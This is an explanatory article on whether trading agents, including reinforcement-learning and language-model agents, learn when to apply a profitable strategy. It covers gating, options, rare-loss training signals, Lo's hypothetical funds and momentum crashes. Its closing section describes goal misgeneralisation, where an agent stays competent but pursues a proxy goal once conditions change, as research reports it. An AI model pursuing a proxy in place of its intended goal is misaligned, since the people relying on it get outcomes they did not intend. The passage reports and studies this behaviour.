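# Whether a trading agent that learns a profitable strategy also learns when to use it

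## What is the difference between learning a trading strategy and learning when to use it?

A trading agent is a computer program that observes a market and places orders without a person approving each one. Some agents are neural networks that learned by trial and error on recorded or simulated prices. Others run on a language model, which reads prices and news as text and writes its orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies related to language-model trading. In 80 of them, the agent issued orders and the researchers measured what those orders earned.

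An agent can learn a profitable trading strategy without learning when that strategy is profitable. Its test record then tends to show many modest gains and a few heavy losses. The example used from here on is a hypothetical agent that gains 2% in 95 of 100 test runs and loses 35% in the other 5. The losses may be due to the strategy itself, to when the agent uses it, or to neither.

### How an agent's trading becomes a score

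Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. At each step the agent observes a state *s* (recent prices, perhaps news, its own holdings), takes an action, and receives a *reward*, a number that in trading is usually the change in the account's value after costs. An *episode* is one run through a market. It begins with starting capital and ends with a *score*, usually the percentage gain.

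The agent's *policy* is its full rule for turning observations into orders. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities of actions. Training usually aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Placing no order is also an action, so an agent that holds no position because the market looks wrong for its methods is still following its policy.

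A final score doesn't show how the account's value changed during the episode. Suppose an account goes from 100 to 120, drops to 90 and finishes at 110. The score is +10%, but the account fell 25% from its peak before recovering. That fall is a *drawdown*, and the largest one in an episode is the maximum drawdown.

Scores on the training episodes are weak evidence of what an agent has learned, because a network can fit chance patterns in them. Testers therefore score the agent only on *held-out* episodes, which are not used in training. Market data should also be split by date, with training on earlier data and testing on later data. Otherwise the agent may profit from information that no trader had at the time. Only 50 of the 80 closed-loop studies that Xia and colleagues examined reported a split of this kind.

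Even a clean split between training and test data does not show what the agent will do in a different kind of market. A *market regime* is a period in which prices follow roughly stable statistical relations, and regimes end. When the test episodes differ in kind from the training episodes, the difference is called *distribution shift*. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that controls this shift. Its six market families include one with persistent drift, one in which price deviations tend to decay, and one with abrupt jumps. Within each family, some held-out episodes change only the price path and its parameters, while others also change how the market appears to the agent or which opponents trade against it.

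### The same rule in two markets

A *strategy* is a way of trading that profits from a particular relation in prices. Its *conditions* are the market states in which that relation holds. The simplest such relation is mean reversion, in which the price moves away from a stable value and then returns to it. The textbook chapter *Pairs Trading* describes how to trade on it by buying below the mean and selling when the price recovers. It adds that a single asset that reliably behaves this way is almost impossible to find, since other traders would compete the profit away. Practitioners usually look instead for a pair of assets whose price difference reverts. The logic is the same for a single share, which is easier to follow.

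Suppose an agent has an account of 12,000 dollars and trades a share with a stable value of 100 dollars. It buys ten shares each time the price falls another 4 dollars, and sells everything when the price is back at 100. In an ordinary episode, the price falls to 88 and then returns to 100. The agent buys at 96, 92 and 88, so it makes 40, 80 and 120 dollars on the three lots, for a total of 240 dollars, or 2% of the account.

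Now suppose the company has lost the business that made its shares worth 100 dollars, and the price falls to 40 and stays there. The agent buys at 96, 92, 88 and every 4-dollar step down to 40, fifteen lots in all. It has spent 10,200 dollars on 150 shares that are now worth 6,000, a loss of 4,200 dollars, or 35% of the account.

The agent borrowed nothing and followed the same rule in both episodes. A stable value existed in the first episode but no longer did in the second. The rule could not detect this change because it compares the price with 100 dollars. As the true value falls, the asset looks like a better bargain and the agent buys more, so the buying signal is strongest when the premise of a stable value has failed most. A trader needs another check on that premise. *Dynamic modeling of mean-reverting spreads for statistical arbitrage* (2008) proposes one for pairs trading, which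 is to re-estimate with each new price whether the difference between the two prices still reverts, and to trigger a stop-loss quickly once it does not.

### One policy contains both parts

Let *h(s)* be the position that the strategy calls for in state *s*, here a number of shares. Let *g(s)* be a number between 0 and 1, the *gate*, which sets how much of that position the agent actually takes. The policy's position is then

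π(s) = g(s) × h(s).

When the gate is at 1, the agent follows the strategy in full, and when it is at 0, the agent holds no position. In the illustration, the gate stayed at 1 while the price fell, and the agent lost 35% of the account. If the gate had dropped to 0 when the price reached 84, the agent would have sold its thirty shares and lost 240 dollars, or 2% of the account.

This protection also causes some losses, because some falls to 84 reverse, and an agent that always sells at 84 takes a loss each time the price would have recovered. To do better, the gate has to respond to something that distinguishes a dip from a repricing, such as news about the company. A gate fixed at one half can't do this. It makes the agent's trades smaller without improving their timing, and the agent gains 1% in the good episodes and loses 17.5% in the bad ones.

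Some systems use a separate component to control when they trade. *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance* (2025) uses meta-labelling, in which one model predicts whether the price will rise or fall and a second model estimates whether to trust that prediction. The "execution rate", the share of predictions that pass the second model, measures how often the system acts on its predictions. In *Trading via Selective Classification* (2021), a single classifier may abstain, and the trader holds no position when it abstains.

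*MetaPS* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) goes further in separating trading strategies from the choice of when to use them. It gives a language model a library of ten stock-trading programs, including momentum following (buying what has been rising), mean reversion and a risk reset. Each day the model picks one program, which produces the trade. To train the model's choices, Chen, Luo and colleagues used 2022–2024 data, running the candidate programs forward from the same market state and labelling the ones that did best. They then tested the model on 2025. Their largest model, with 9 billion parameters, returned 32.69% before this training and 50.29% after it, and its maximum drawdown fell from 27.30% to 15.29%. The programs were identical in both runs, so better selection probably explains much of the gain, though the model also fills in some coarse execution fields.

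This is decent evidence that an agent can learn selection as a separate skill, but weaker evidence that the agent learned when to be careful. The test covers one calendar year, in which the trained model mostly chose momentum following. The model's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to variability, was 0.668, below the 0.828 from choosing programs at random.

An ordinary trading network uses a single set of weights to turn prices into orders, so it has no separate component corresponding to *g*. Chen and colleagues describe direct generation of trades as entangling two separable decisions, the choice of market logic and its execution. The network may well compute something like a gate internally, but nobody can identify it from the architecture.

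Trading agents built on language models can put into words when a strategy should be used. Some keep a *skill document*, written instructions that the agent revises from experience and reads before later decisions while the model's weights stay fixed. Such a document may contain the sentence "buy falls only when no news explains them." This sentence describes a gate, but it works as one only if the agent's orders change when news arrives.

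So a tester has to infer the gate from behaviour, but the orders show only π(s), the product of the gate and the strategy. Any policy could be described as a strategy equal to π with a gate fixed at 1, which would rule out timing errors by definition. To separate the two, the tester must first name a strategy *h*, such as the buying rule above. Dividing π(s) by h(s) then gives the gate wherever the strategy calls for a position. If the ratio is negative or greater than 1, the agent is doing something other than the named strategy, and the tester should pick a different *h*.

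### The options framework

Reinforcement learning has had a formal version of this distinction since 1999. Sutton and colleagues wanted agents that could choose among whole courses of action, such as opening a door, as well as single movements. They called such a course of action an *option* and defined it by three components:

- an initiation set *I*, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy π, which selects actions while the option runs;
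- a termination condition β(s), the probability that the option stops on reaching state *s*.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the options framework as the most widely used formalism for actions that extend over time. One of the 1999 examples is a robot with a routine for docking at its battery charger. The routine needs to work only where the charger is in sight, so those states form the initiation set. The option terminates when the robot has docked or leaves the region where the routine applies.

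Buying after falls fits the same template. The buying rule is the option's policy. Its initiation set would contain states in which the price is low *and* prices still revert. The option would terminate when the price recovers or when there is evidence of a lasting repricing. For options that depend only on the current state, Sutton and colleagues also consider it natural to let an option continue only in states where it could have started. A trader following this rule would close any position it would not open today. They also allow options with a time limit, which would let the agent stop waiting for a recovery that has taken too long.

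An initiation set is similar to the gate *g(s)* but not equivalent. It marks where an option *may* start, and a permitted option can still be a poor choice. In the 1999 framework, a higher-level policy chooses among the permitted options, which can include standing aside. The gate therefore covers permission, choice and termination together. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) doubts that initiation sets are justified by whether an option can be executed in a state, and defends them as a way to save computation by considering fewer options in each state. *LISPR* (2020) is closer to what a trader needs because it learns each initiation set from a prediction of whether the option will succeed.

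Sutton and colleagues also proved that if an agent drops its current option whenever choosing afresh is worth more than continuing, the resulting policy is never worse than running each option to its end, and it is strictly better from any state where such an interruption can occur. In their navigation example, an agent needed 600 steps to reach the goal when it had to finish each option and 474 when it could interrupt them. The best possible route took 425. The theorem assumes that the agent knows the correct values of continuing and of choosing afresh. An agent that still values the share at 100 dollars as the price falls will keep overestimating the value of continuing, so it will have no reason to stop.

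Researchers have worked less on where options should start than on how they should act. *LISPR* observed that studies tended to learn policies and termination functions but not initiation sets. According to the overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), researchers often assume that an option can start in any state. The overview also notes that practical systems sometimes replace the yes-or-no initiation set with a degree between 0 and 1, which is the form of *g(s)*.

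### Three ways to lose 35%

A score of −35% is compatible with three quite different faults, or rather with two faults and a misfortune.

The strategy itself may be bad. The share may never have had a stable value, and the apparent pattern was noise in the training data, or the recoveries may be real but too small to cover trading costs. In either case, *h* loses money on average even in the states that were supposed to suit it, and a gate can prevent these losses only by never letting *h* trade.

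Another possibility is that the strategy is good but the agent used it at the wrong time. Prices revert in most episodes, and the strategy earns its 2%. In the losing episode, the agent kept buying even though its observations contained evidence of a repricing, such as a report that the company had lost its main customer. Given the same information, a different rule for when to use the strategy would have avoided most of the loss.

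A sound policy can produce the same loss through bad luck. Suppose that falls of this depth without news had nearly always reversed, and that nothing the agent could observe distinguished this one. Then buying was the right decision on the evidence, even though it lost money. Whether a policy is sound depends on the objective, because a bet that is favourable on average can still be terrible for an account that could not survive losing it.

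Bad timing differs from bad luck in what the trader could have known at the time, which is often hard to establish even afterwards. In the week of 6 August 2007, some hedge funds that used computer models to trade shares suffered unprecedented losses. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* simulated a simple market-making strategy on transaction data. The strategy lost heavily that week but made money before and after, so it was probably not a bad strategy. The paper examines the hypothesis that many funds with similar portfolios were selling at once, and finds evidence that the selling had begun in July. Holding full positions into August was a timing error if a fund could have seen this in July, but bad luck if the pattern became visible only in later reconstruction. A fund that permanently shut the strategy down after that week would have missed the profits that followed.

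To tell the three apart, an experimenter has to run tests that control whether the strategy's conditions hold, because winning episodes provide almost no evidence about whether the agent has learned when to use the strategy. While prices revert, an agent that always uses the strategy places the same orders and earns the same 2% as an agent that uses it only when prices revert.

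## How can an agent profit in most episodes and still be a bad trader?

Two agents that place the same orders while prices revert can still end up with very different account balances. The difference depends on how often prices fail to revert and how much each agent loses when that happens. In the illustration, an agent that profits in 95 of 100 episodes is still a bad trader because prices fail to revert in the other 5, and it loses 35% of its account each time.

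### What the illustration adds up to

The agent's average score is

0.95 × 2% − 0.05 × 35% = 1.90% − 1.75% = +0.15%.

So the agent barely makes money on average. Its average profit falls to zero if the share of bad episodes rises from 5% to 5.4%, or if the share stays at 5% and the loss in a bad episode grows from 35% to 38%.

This average treats every episode as starting with the same amount of money. That is true of a test that resets the account each time. A real account carries its gains and losses forward, so the percentages multiply. After a 35% loss, the account needs a gain of about 54% to recover, which takes 22 winning episodes. But the agent gets only 19 winning episodes for each losing one. Nineteen wins and one loss leave it with

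1.02¹⁹ × 0.65 ≈ 0.947

of its starting capital. That is a compounded loss of about 0.27% an episode, and over 100 episodes the account shrinks by about 24%.

Both calculations are correct. Across many separate accounts, average capital would be up about 16% after 100 episodes, because an account that meets no bad episodes grows sevenfold and pulls up the average. But if bad episodes occur independently, about 56% of the accounts end below their starting value. An investor who could spread money over thousands of independent accounts might accept this, but an agent with a single account should care more about compounded growth.

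Cutting every position by the same fraction can stop the agent's capital from shrinking, but it leaves almost no profit. At half size, the capital still shrinks, though by under 2% over 100 episodes. The best fixed size for growth is about 21% of the original positions, which grows the account by less than 2% over 100 episodes. To do much better, the agent has to trade less in bad episodes than in good ones.

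### What a gate is worth

Suppose the agent has a perfect gate, so it trades in every good episode and doesn't trade in any bad one, where it scores zero. Its average score rises from 0.15% to 0.95 × 2% = 1.9%.

A realistic gate makes mistakes. Let *p* be the share of bad episodes, *L* the loss in a bad episode and *m* the gain in a good one. Let *h* be the share of bad episodes that the gate avoids, and *f* the share of good episodes that it wrongly skips. The average score without a gate is

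(1 − p)m − pL,

and with the gate it is

(1 − p)(1 − f)m − p(1 − h)L.

Subtracting the first from the second gives the value of the gate, *phL − (1 − p)fm*. The gate therefore raises the average only if

p·h·L > (1 − p)·f·m.

The left side is the loss avoided, and the right side is the profit forgone. A gate that skips 60% of bad episodes and 10% of good ones avoids an average loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × 35% = 1.05% per episode and forgoes an average profit of 0.95 × 0.1 × 2% = 0.19%. The average score rises by 0.86 percentage points, to 1.01%.

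| Policy in the illustration | Average score | Compounded growth per episode | 100 dollars after 100 episodes, in the expected proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trade | 0.15% | −0.27% | 76 dollars |
| Always trade at half size | 0.075% | −0.02% | 98 dollars |
| Avoid 60% of bad episodes, skip 10% of good ones | 1.01% | 0.84% | 230 dollars |
| Perfect gate | 1.9% | 1.90% | 656 dollars |

The imperfect gate is usually wrong when it closes. In 100 episodes, it keeps the agent out of 12.5 on average, and 9.5 of those would have been profitable. It is still valuable because a false alarm costs 2%, while a correct warning saves 35%. Someone who judged the gate by how often its warnings came true would wrongly discard it.

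The rarer bad episodes are, the better the gate must be at picking them out to raise the average. Rearranging the inequality gives *h/f > (1 − p)m/(pL)*. In the illustration, the right side is about 1.09, so a gate slightly better than chance raises the average. If only 1% of episodes were bad, the right side would be about 5.7. The imperfect gate's *h/f* is 6, barely above that, so it would add almost nothing to the average, though it would still prevent most disasters.

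These formulas assume the gate acts before the episode begins. A gate that closes partway through, like the earlier sale at 84 dollars, saves less than *L*, and its false alarms can cost more than *m*.

A trader could instead limit losses by buying insurance. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) considers a fund with an expected annual return of 10% and a standard deviation of 75%. If the fund could never lose more than 20% in a year, its expected return would rise to 20.9%. But Lo estimates that a contract guaranteeing this floor would cost 15.4% of the portfolio, which is more than the floor adds to the expected return. A gate can be cheaper than such a contract only if the agent can recognise bad episodes.

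### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo also designed a hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, with many gains and few heavy losses. He simulated it on market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund gained an average of 3.7% a month, against 1.4% for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It lost money in 6 of the 96 months, compared with 36 for the index. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.94, about twice the index's 0.98.

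The strategy behind this record needed no forecasting skill. Each month, the fund sold put options on the index. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell at a fixed price, the *strike*, so the seller in effect insures the buyer against a fall. The fund chose strikes about 7% below the index and maturities of up to three months. As long as the index stayed above the strike, the fund kept what the buyers had paid. In August 1998 the index fell 8.9% and the fund lost 18.3%. It lost another 16.2% in September, bringing its two-month loss to almost a third of its capital.

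A gate would have helped if it had closed before August. If it had closed after September, in response to the losses, the fund would have missed gains of 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November, its two best months of the eight years. The fund finished the year up 87.3%.

 A large loss is therefore a poor signal for this strategy on its own.

The simulation also doesn't show how much the fund could lose. In those eight years, the index never fell by more than 8.9% in a month. A 20% fall would have cost the fund far more than 18.3%, and its monthly returns barely indicate how much more.

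Lo does not treat this kind of risk as a mistake in itself. Catastrophe insurers also collect steady payments and occasionally suffer huge losses, but they estimate the probabilities and hold reserves to match. A strategy with many small gains and a few large losses can be sound if the gains cover the losses and the account is large enough to absorb them. In the illustration, the gains barely cover the losses on average, and a single account that carries its losses forward tends to shrink.

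### Why the losses get so large

One reason is that some strategies buy more as they lose. If the agent in the illustration had stopped after its first three lots, it would have lost 13% of the account. The other twelve lots added 22 percentage points to the loss.

Lo's second hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, trades in a similar way. It held 5,850 shares of one of its 500 securities at a price of 40.25 dollars. A week later, the price had fallen to 36.50 dollars, the fund held 33,013 shares, and its borrowing against the position had grown from about 249,000 dollars to 1.24 million. Lo chose these trades to reproduce the payoff of having sold a put option on the share, though an investor reading them might see an ordinary contrarian who buys on dips. A rule that buys as prices fall can therefore carry the same kind of risk as selling put options, even if the account never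 contains an option.

*Leverage*, trading with borrowed money, enlarges both gains and losses. With positions twice as large, the agent in the illustration would gain 4% or lose 70% in each episode, ignoring interest. Its average score would double to 0.30%, but its capital would shrink by about 90% over 100 episodes. With positions three times as large, it would lose more than its whole account in one bad episode. After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets called controlling excessive leverage the principal policy issue in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*.

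Borrowing can also take away the agent's choice of when to sell. Suppose an agent has 12,000 dollars, borrows another 12,000, and buys shares worth 24,000. The shares fall by a quarter to 18,000 dollars, so the agent has 6,000 left after subtracting its debt. If the lender requires the agent to own at least half of the position, the agent must sell 6,000 dollars' worth of shares and use the money to repay half the debt. If the price then returns to its starting point, the remaining shares will be worth 16,000 dollars against a debt of 6,000. Even if the agent correctly predicted the recovery, it will have lost 2,000 dollars because it had to sell a third of its shares at the lower price.

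Forced sales do more damage in an *illiquid* market, where selling a lot quickly pushes the price down. The lower price reduces the value of other borrowers' collateral, so they may have to sell too. Lo describes this sequence in the panic after Russia's default in August 1998.

Illiquidity can also make the earlier gains look safer than they were. When a security rarely trades, the fund manager has to estimate its value and can smooth the reported returns, which makes one month's return resemble the last. Lo found statistically significant correlation of this kind in 8 of 12 hedge funds and in none of 10 mutual funds, although some trading strategies can also produce it in liquid markets.

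Holding many positions offers less protection than their usual correlations suggest. In one of Lo's models, a shock hits all funds with probability 0.001 in each period, and its variance is ten times that of each fund's own fluctuations. The correlation between two funds is below 0.01 overall but about 0.91 during the shock. An agent that buys dips in twenty apparently unrelated shares could lose on all twenty at once.

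### Momentum crashes

*Momentum Crashes* (Daniel and Moskowitz, 2015) tests whether a trader could have predicted a strategy's losses, which neither of Lo's simulations does. The strategy bets that past performance will continue. Each month, it ranks US shares by their returns over the previous year, leaving out the latest month. It buys the top tenth and sells short the bottom tenth, which means selling borrowed shares and profiting if they can be bought back for less.

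Between 1927 and March 2013, this strategy earned an average of about 18% a year before trading costs. It also lost 61% in July 1932 and 74% the next month. The market was rising in all 15 of the strategy's worst months, and in 14 of them it had fallen over the preceding two years.

After a long market decline, the worst performers include companies close to bankruptcy, whose shares rise sharply on good news. The momentum strategy has bet against these shares. Between March and May 2009, the past losers rose by 163% and the past winners by 8%. Daniel and Moskowitz compare momentum in a falling market to selling call options, which pay their buyers when prices rise, because the strategy gains a little if the market keeps falling and loses a lot if it rebounds.

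A simple gate would stop trading whenever the market's return over the past two years is negative, as it was in 183 of 1,035 months. Daniel and Moskowitz's regression implies that momentum lost an average of about 0.67% in those months and gained about 1.96% in the others. By this arithmetic, the gate would have raised the average return only from about 1.5% to 1.6% a month, but it would have avoided 14 of the 15 worst months. Most of the months it skipped were not crashes, but together they were not profitable enough to justify the risk.

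Daniel and Moskowitz use a more refined rule, which sets the position in proportion to the strategy's forecast return divided by its forecast variance. The return forecast falls when the market has both declined over two years and recently been volatile. Chicago Booth's *Understanding Momentum Crashes* explains that moving entirely into cash whenever volatility appears would be impractical, so the rule varies the size of the position. Unlike a gate between 0 and 1, it can also enlarge or reverse the position, which ranged from 5.4 times the normal size to a reversed bet of 0.6 times the normal size.

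The forecasts were re-estimated each month from past data alone, to check whether an investor could have used the rule at the time. From 1934 to 2013, the Sharpe ratio was 0.68 for the unadjusted strategy and 1.19 for the adjusted one. Most of the improvement came from adjusting for volatility, since dividing the position by recent variance, with no forecast of returns, gave a ratio of 1.13.

This is good evidence that a trader can recognise bad conditions for momentum in advance, but the returns leave out trading costs, and the adjusted strategy trades and borrows more. The monthly re-estimation also doesn't remove all hindsight, because Daniel and Moskowitz chose the form of the forecast after the crashes of 1932 and 2009. To guard against data mining, they applied the rule to other countries and asset classes, and it markedly improved the Sharpe ratio in all of them except government bonds.

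Hindsight can make a bad timing rule look good. An earlier proposal offset the strategy's exposure to the market using estimates from the months *after* each trade. Daniel and Moskowitz show that this hedged strategy avoids the crash of the 1930s. When they estimated the exposure from earlier months, as a real investor would have to, the hedged strategy did worse over that period than the unhedged one.

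Their real-time forecasts also show how a sound gate can weaken just before it is needed. In the bear markets before the losses of 2001 and 2009, prices at first kept falling and momentum kept earning money. Each profitable month lowered the estimated danger. Then the market rebounded and momentum lost money. A trader who learns from recent results would have had the least reason to heed the gate's warning shortly before those losses.

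### Whether such timing works elsewhere

Bozovic (2024) argues that volatility should be a useful signal because it tends to persist, whereas short-term returns are hard to predict. A trader who can't forecast a crash may still recognize that the market has become dangerous.

That doesn't make the signal useful for every strategy. Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues (2020), in *On the performance of volatility-managed portfolios*, tested 103 share-trading strategies with and without reducing positions after volatile months. The adjusted version had the higher Sharpe ratio in 53 cases and the original in 50. Only eight of the improvements were statistically significant, mostly in strategies related to momentum. The researchers then combined the two versions, using only past data to choose the proportions. In 72 of the 103 cases, an investor who dislikes risk would have been better off with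 the original alone. Their main explanation is that proportions that had worked in the past often stopped working.

DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2022), in *A Multifactor Perspective on Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, cite earlier work in which trading costs also erase the gains from volatility timing. They report that their own method, which adjusts several strategies together as market volatility changes, beats its fixed version on new data after costs. So timing may still help in a better design, but the simple version doesn't reliably do so.

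Even for momentum, researchers disagree about how detailed the rule for when to use it should be. Fan, Li and Liu's *Risk adjusted momentum strategies* compared two rules on 55 futures contracts. One only targets constant volatility, while the other, from Daniel and Moskowitz, also uses a return forecast. The simpler rule did better. The case for reducing momentum positions in volatile markets is therefore stronger than the case for any particular forecast of momentum's returns.

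Daniel and Moskowitz could study these conditions because they had 86 years of data. Only one of the 15 worst months on their list falls between 1940 and 1999, and it is the mildest. An agent trained on those six decades would have seen hundreds of months in which momentum was profitable and almost none of the crashes.

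## Why does training teach the strategy more readily than its conditions?

Nearly every training episode gives an agent practice in the strategy, but learning when to stand aside requires more. The agent needs crashes to learn from, observations that let it recognise a dangerous market, and a reward that makes standing aside worthwhile. Training is often inadequate in all three respects. A longer price history would provide more crashes, but that may not be enough.

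### Rare losses give few lessons

Suppose prices fail to revert in 2% of training episodes, so the agent meets about 20 such episodes in 1,000. To learn that standing aside beats buying in those episodes, it has to try both. If it stands aside at random in 5% of episodes, it will do so in only about one of the 20. The 20 may also be less varied than their number suggests, because they could all come from the same crisis if a developer cuts overlapping episodes from one price history.

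Training for the highest expected reward doesn't ignore these episodes. Many trading agents learn by *policy-gradient* methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower the probability of actions that turned out worse. The difference between the outcome and the expectation is the *advantage*. If a share *p* of episodes are bad, the average change to the policy is

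p × (average change from bad episodes) + (1 − p) × (average change from good episodes).

A loss of 35% causes a much larger change than a gain of 2%, which partly makes up for a small *p*. So on average, rare losses count as much in training as they do in the expected score.

But this average takes many episodes to emerge. If the algorithm updates the policy after every 64 episodes and 2% are bad, then 27% of updates include no bad episodes. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) gives a bound of √ε on the signal-to-noise ratio of a single episode's gradient when all the reward comes from an event with probability ε. This bound applies to the contribution of the bad episodes, taken on its own. At 2%, the ratio is at most 0.14, so the algorithm must average at least 50 episodes before the signal is as large as the noise.

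Ecoffet and André (2021), in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, found this difficulty in an experiment where an agent had to choose a partner to cooperate with, and most candidates would not cooperate whatever it offered. Policy-gradient methods had difficulty finding the best policy when good candidates were rare. An evolution strategy, which searches over whole policies without using a policy gradient, was unaffected by rarity. So some of the difficulty comes from the training method, though no method can learn from crashes that are missing from its training data.

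### Clipping and normalisation can weaken the signal further

Developers often rescale rewards to keep training stable. One way is to *clip* them, replacing any reward outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. Work on Atari games clipped rewards so that one algorithm could learn many games. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that an agent trained this way learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size.

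Clipping can make the worse policy look better. Suppose a developer clips episode scores at ±2% in the illustration. The average for the agent that always trades rises from 0.15% to 1.80%. The average for the imperfect gate from the previous section, which avoids 60% of bad episodes and skips 10% of good ones, rises from 1.01% to only 1.67%. Training on clipped scores would therefore teach the agent to abandon the gate, even though the gate earns more. Clipping the reward at each step does less harm when a loss builds up slowly, because each small loss may stay inside the range, but it would still remove most of the loss from a sudden collapse.

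Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that this often helps training in practice, even though it changes the direction of the gradient.

The division preserves the relative sizes of gains and losses within a batch, but not across batches. Suppose 63 of 64 episodes gain 2% and one loses 35%. The losing episode's normalised advantage is −√63, or about −7.9. It would be the same if the loss were 70%, because a larger loss raises the standard deviation in proportion. In a batch without a bad episode, where scores vary by about half a percentage point, the algorithm divides by 0.5. In the batch with the loss, it divides by about 4.6. Relative to small differences between ordinary episodes, the loss therefore counts for about a ninth of what it would without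 the division.

Normalisation can amplify rare outcomes as well as shrink them. *TRiMS* (2026) reports that it excessively amplifies a lone success when a language model's answers each score 0 or 1. A group with one correct answer has a smaller spread than an evenly split group, so the algorithm divides by a smaller number. A large trading loss increases the spread, so normalisation shrinks it.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) explains that normalisation turns estimation noise into a large training signal when the spread is small, as it is in uneventful batches. Removing normalisation improved validation results on competition mathematics. Both experiments used reasoning tasks, so the claim that normalisation weakens a trading agent's rare losses is still supported only by the arithmetic above.

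### The agent observes prices, not regimes

Even an agent trained on many bad markets has to recognise the next one, because its observations don't include a label for the current regime. If a good market and a bad one give the agent identical observations, its policy must treat them identically.

In that case, expected-reward training pushes the gate either fully open or fully closed. With a gate fixed at *g*, the agent in the illustration averages *g* × 0.15%, which is highest at *g* = 1. Training therefore opens the gate fully, even though about a fifth of that size would be best for an account that compounds. If bad episodes were slightly more common, the average would turn negative and training would close the gate completely.

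The agent could watch its own profits for signs that the strategy has stopped working, but this is slow. The *Sharpe ratio* is a strategy's average annual return above that of cash, divided by the standard deviation of its annual returns. In *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017) measure profit in units of annual volatility, so the Sharpe ratio equals the expected profit per year.

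In these units, a single year's profit has a standard deviation of 1. Over *T* years, the random variations partly cancel, and the average annual profit has a standard deviation of 1/√T. If the Sharpe ratio drops by Δ, the expected average drops by Δ as well. This drop equals *z* standard deviations when Δ = z/√T, which gives

T = (z/Δ)².

A fall in the Sharpe ratio from 1 to 0 therefore takes about four years to detect at *z* = 2. The table shows other cases and the chance that a strategy that still works would fail a single check.

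| Drop in annual Sharpe ratio | z = 1 (16% false alarms) | z = 2 (2.3%) | z = 3 (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 years | 16 years | 36 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 4 years | 9 years |
| 2 | 3 months | 1 year | 2¼ years |

These times are optimistic. After four years, a strategy whose Sharpe ratio has fallen from 1 to 0 has only an even chance of having crossed the threshold at *z* = 2. Raising that chance to 84% takes nine years. The formula also assumes that the trader knows the old Sharpe ratio and the date when it might have changed. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, puts the standard error of a Sharpe ratio of 1, estimated from three years of data, at about 0.71, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7.

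A trader who sees an extreme drawdown still can't tell whether the strategy was unlucky or never as good as it seemed. Rej and colleagues calculated how long a drawdown could last if the strategy were still working. Only 5% of such drawdowns last longer than about 2.14/S² years, where *S* is the Sharpe ratio, so this threshold follows the same inverse-square rule. For a ten-year record with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, there is a 5% chance that the latest drawdown has lasted seven years or more.

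The depth of a drawdown is also an ambiguous sign that a strategy has stopped working. Landolfi simulated strategies that kept a Sharpe ratio of 1 for three years. With annual volatility of 10%, the median strategy had a maximum drawdown of about 12%, and one in ten had a drawdown of at least 19%. An agent that stopped using a strategy after a 12% drawdown would abandon about half of these sound strategies.

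Any rule for noticing a change trades delay against false alarms. A lower *z* gives a quicker warning but more often stops a strategy that still works, and frequent checks create more chances for a false alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) sets out a lower bound on the delay. When false alarms must be rare, even the best rule has an average delay of about

ln(γ) / I,

where γ is the average time between false alarms and *I* is the information that each new observation gives about the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the bound as a budget. A rule with fewer false alarms must collect more evidence before it stops, and *I* is the rate at which evidence arrives.

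That paper applies the bound to detecting when a language model starts to hallucinate, and estimates that each token provides about 3.5 nats of information. For normally distributed profits, a drop of Δ in the Sharpe ratio provides Δ²/2 nats a year. If Δ is 1, that is half a nat a year, so each doubling of the time between false alarms adds about 1.4 years to the minimum detection delay. An agent whose training episodes last a few months will therefore rarely see enough profit data in one episode to learn that its strategy has decayed.

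The agent in the illustration has a different problem, because its profits can look normal until the collapse. A 35% loss is obvious, but only after the money is gone, so the agent needs a warning from something other than profit.

Such warnings can help. *Conformal Kelly* (2026) tested a gauge that rises when returns fall outside a model's predicted range more often than usual. Reducing positions when the gauge rose cut the maximum drawdown from 27.7% to 19.0%. It also cut growth by about 2.5 percentage points, contrary to the leading hypothesis that growth would rise. None of the 40 control runs had a smaller maximum drawdown, so the timing of the reductions probably mattered. The gauge did not reduce typical drawdowns, so it mainly protects against the worst falls. These results come from development data.

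### Different policies can earn the same training score

If every price fall in the training data reverses, an agent that buys falls only when prices tend to revert earns the same as one that buys every fall, so the data don't determine which policy the agent learns. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem *underspecification* in 2020.

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a related failure in reinforcement learning, which they called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. During training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does nearly as well as one that has learned to find cheese. It does worse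 once the cheese is moved.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that training could accept a policy that pursues the proxy if few training situations separate the proxy from the true goal. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a share α of training situations separate the two, and training stops within ε of the best possible expected score. If α is no greater than ε, such a policy exists, and it does badly once those situations become common.

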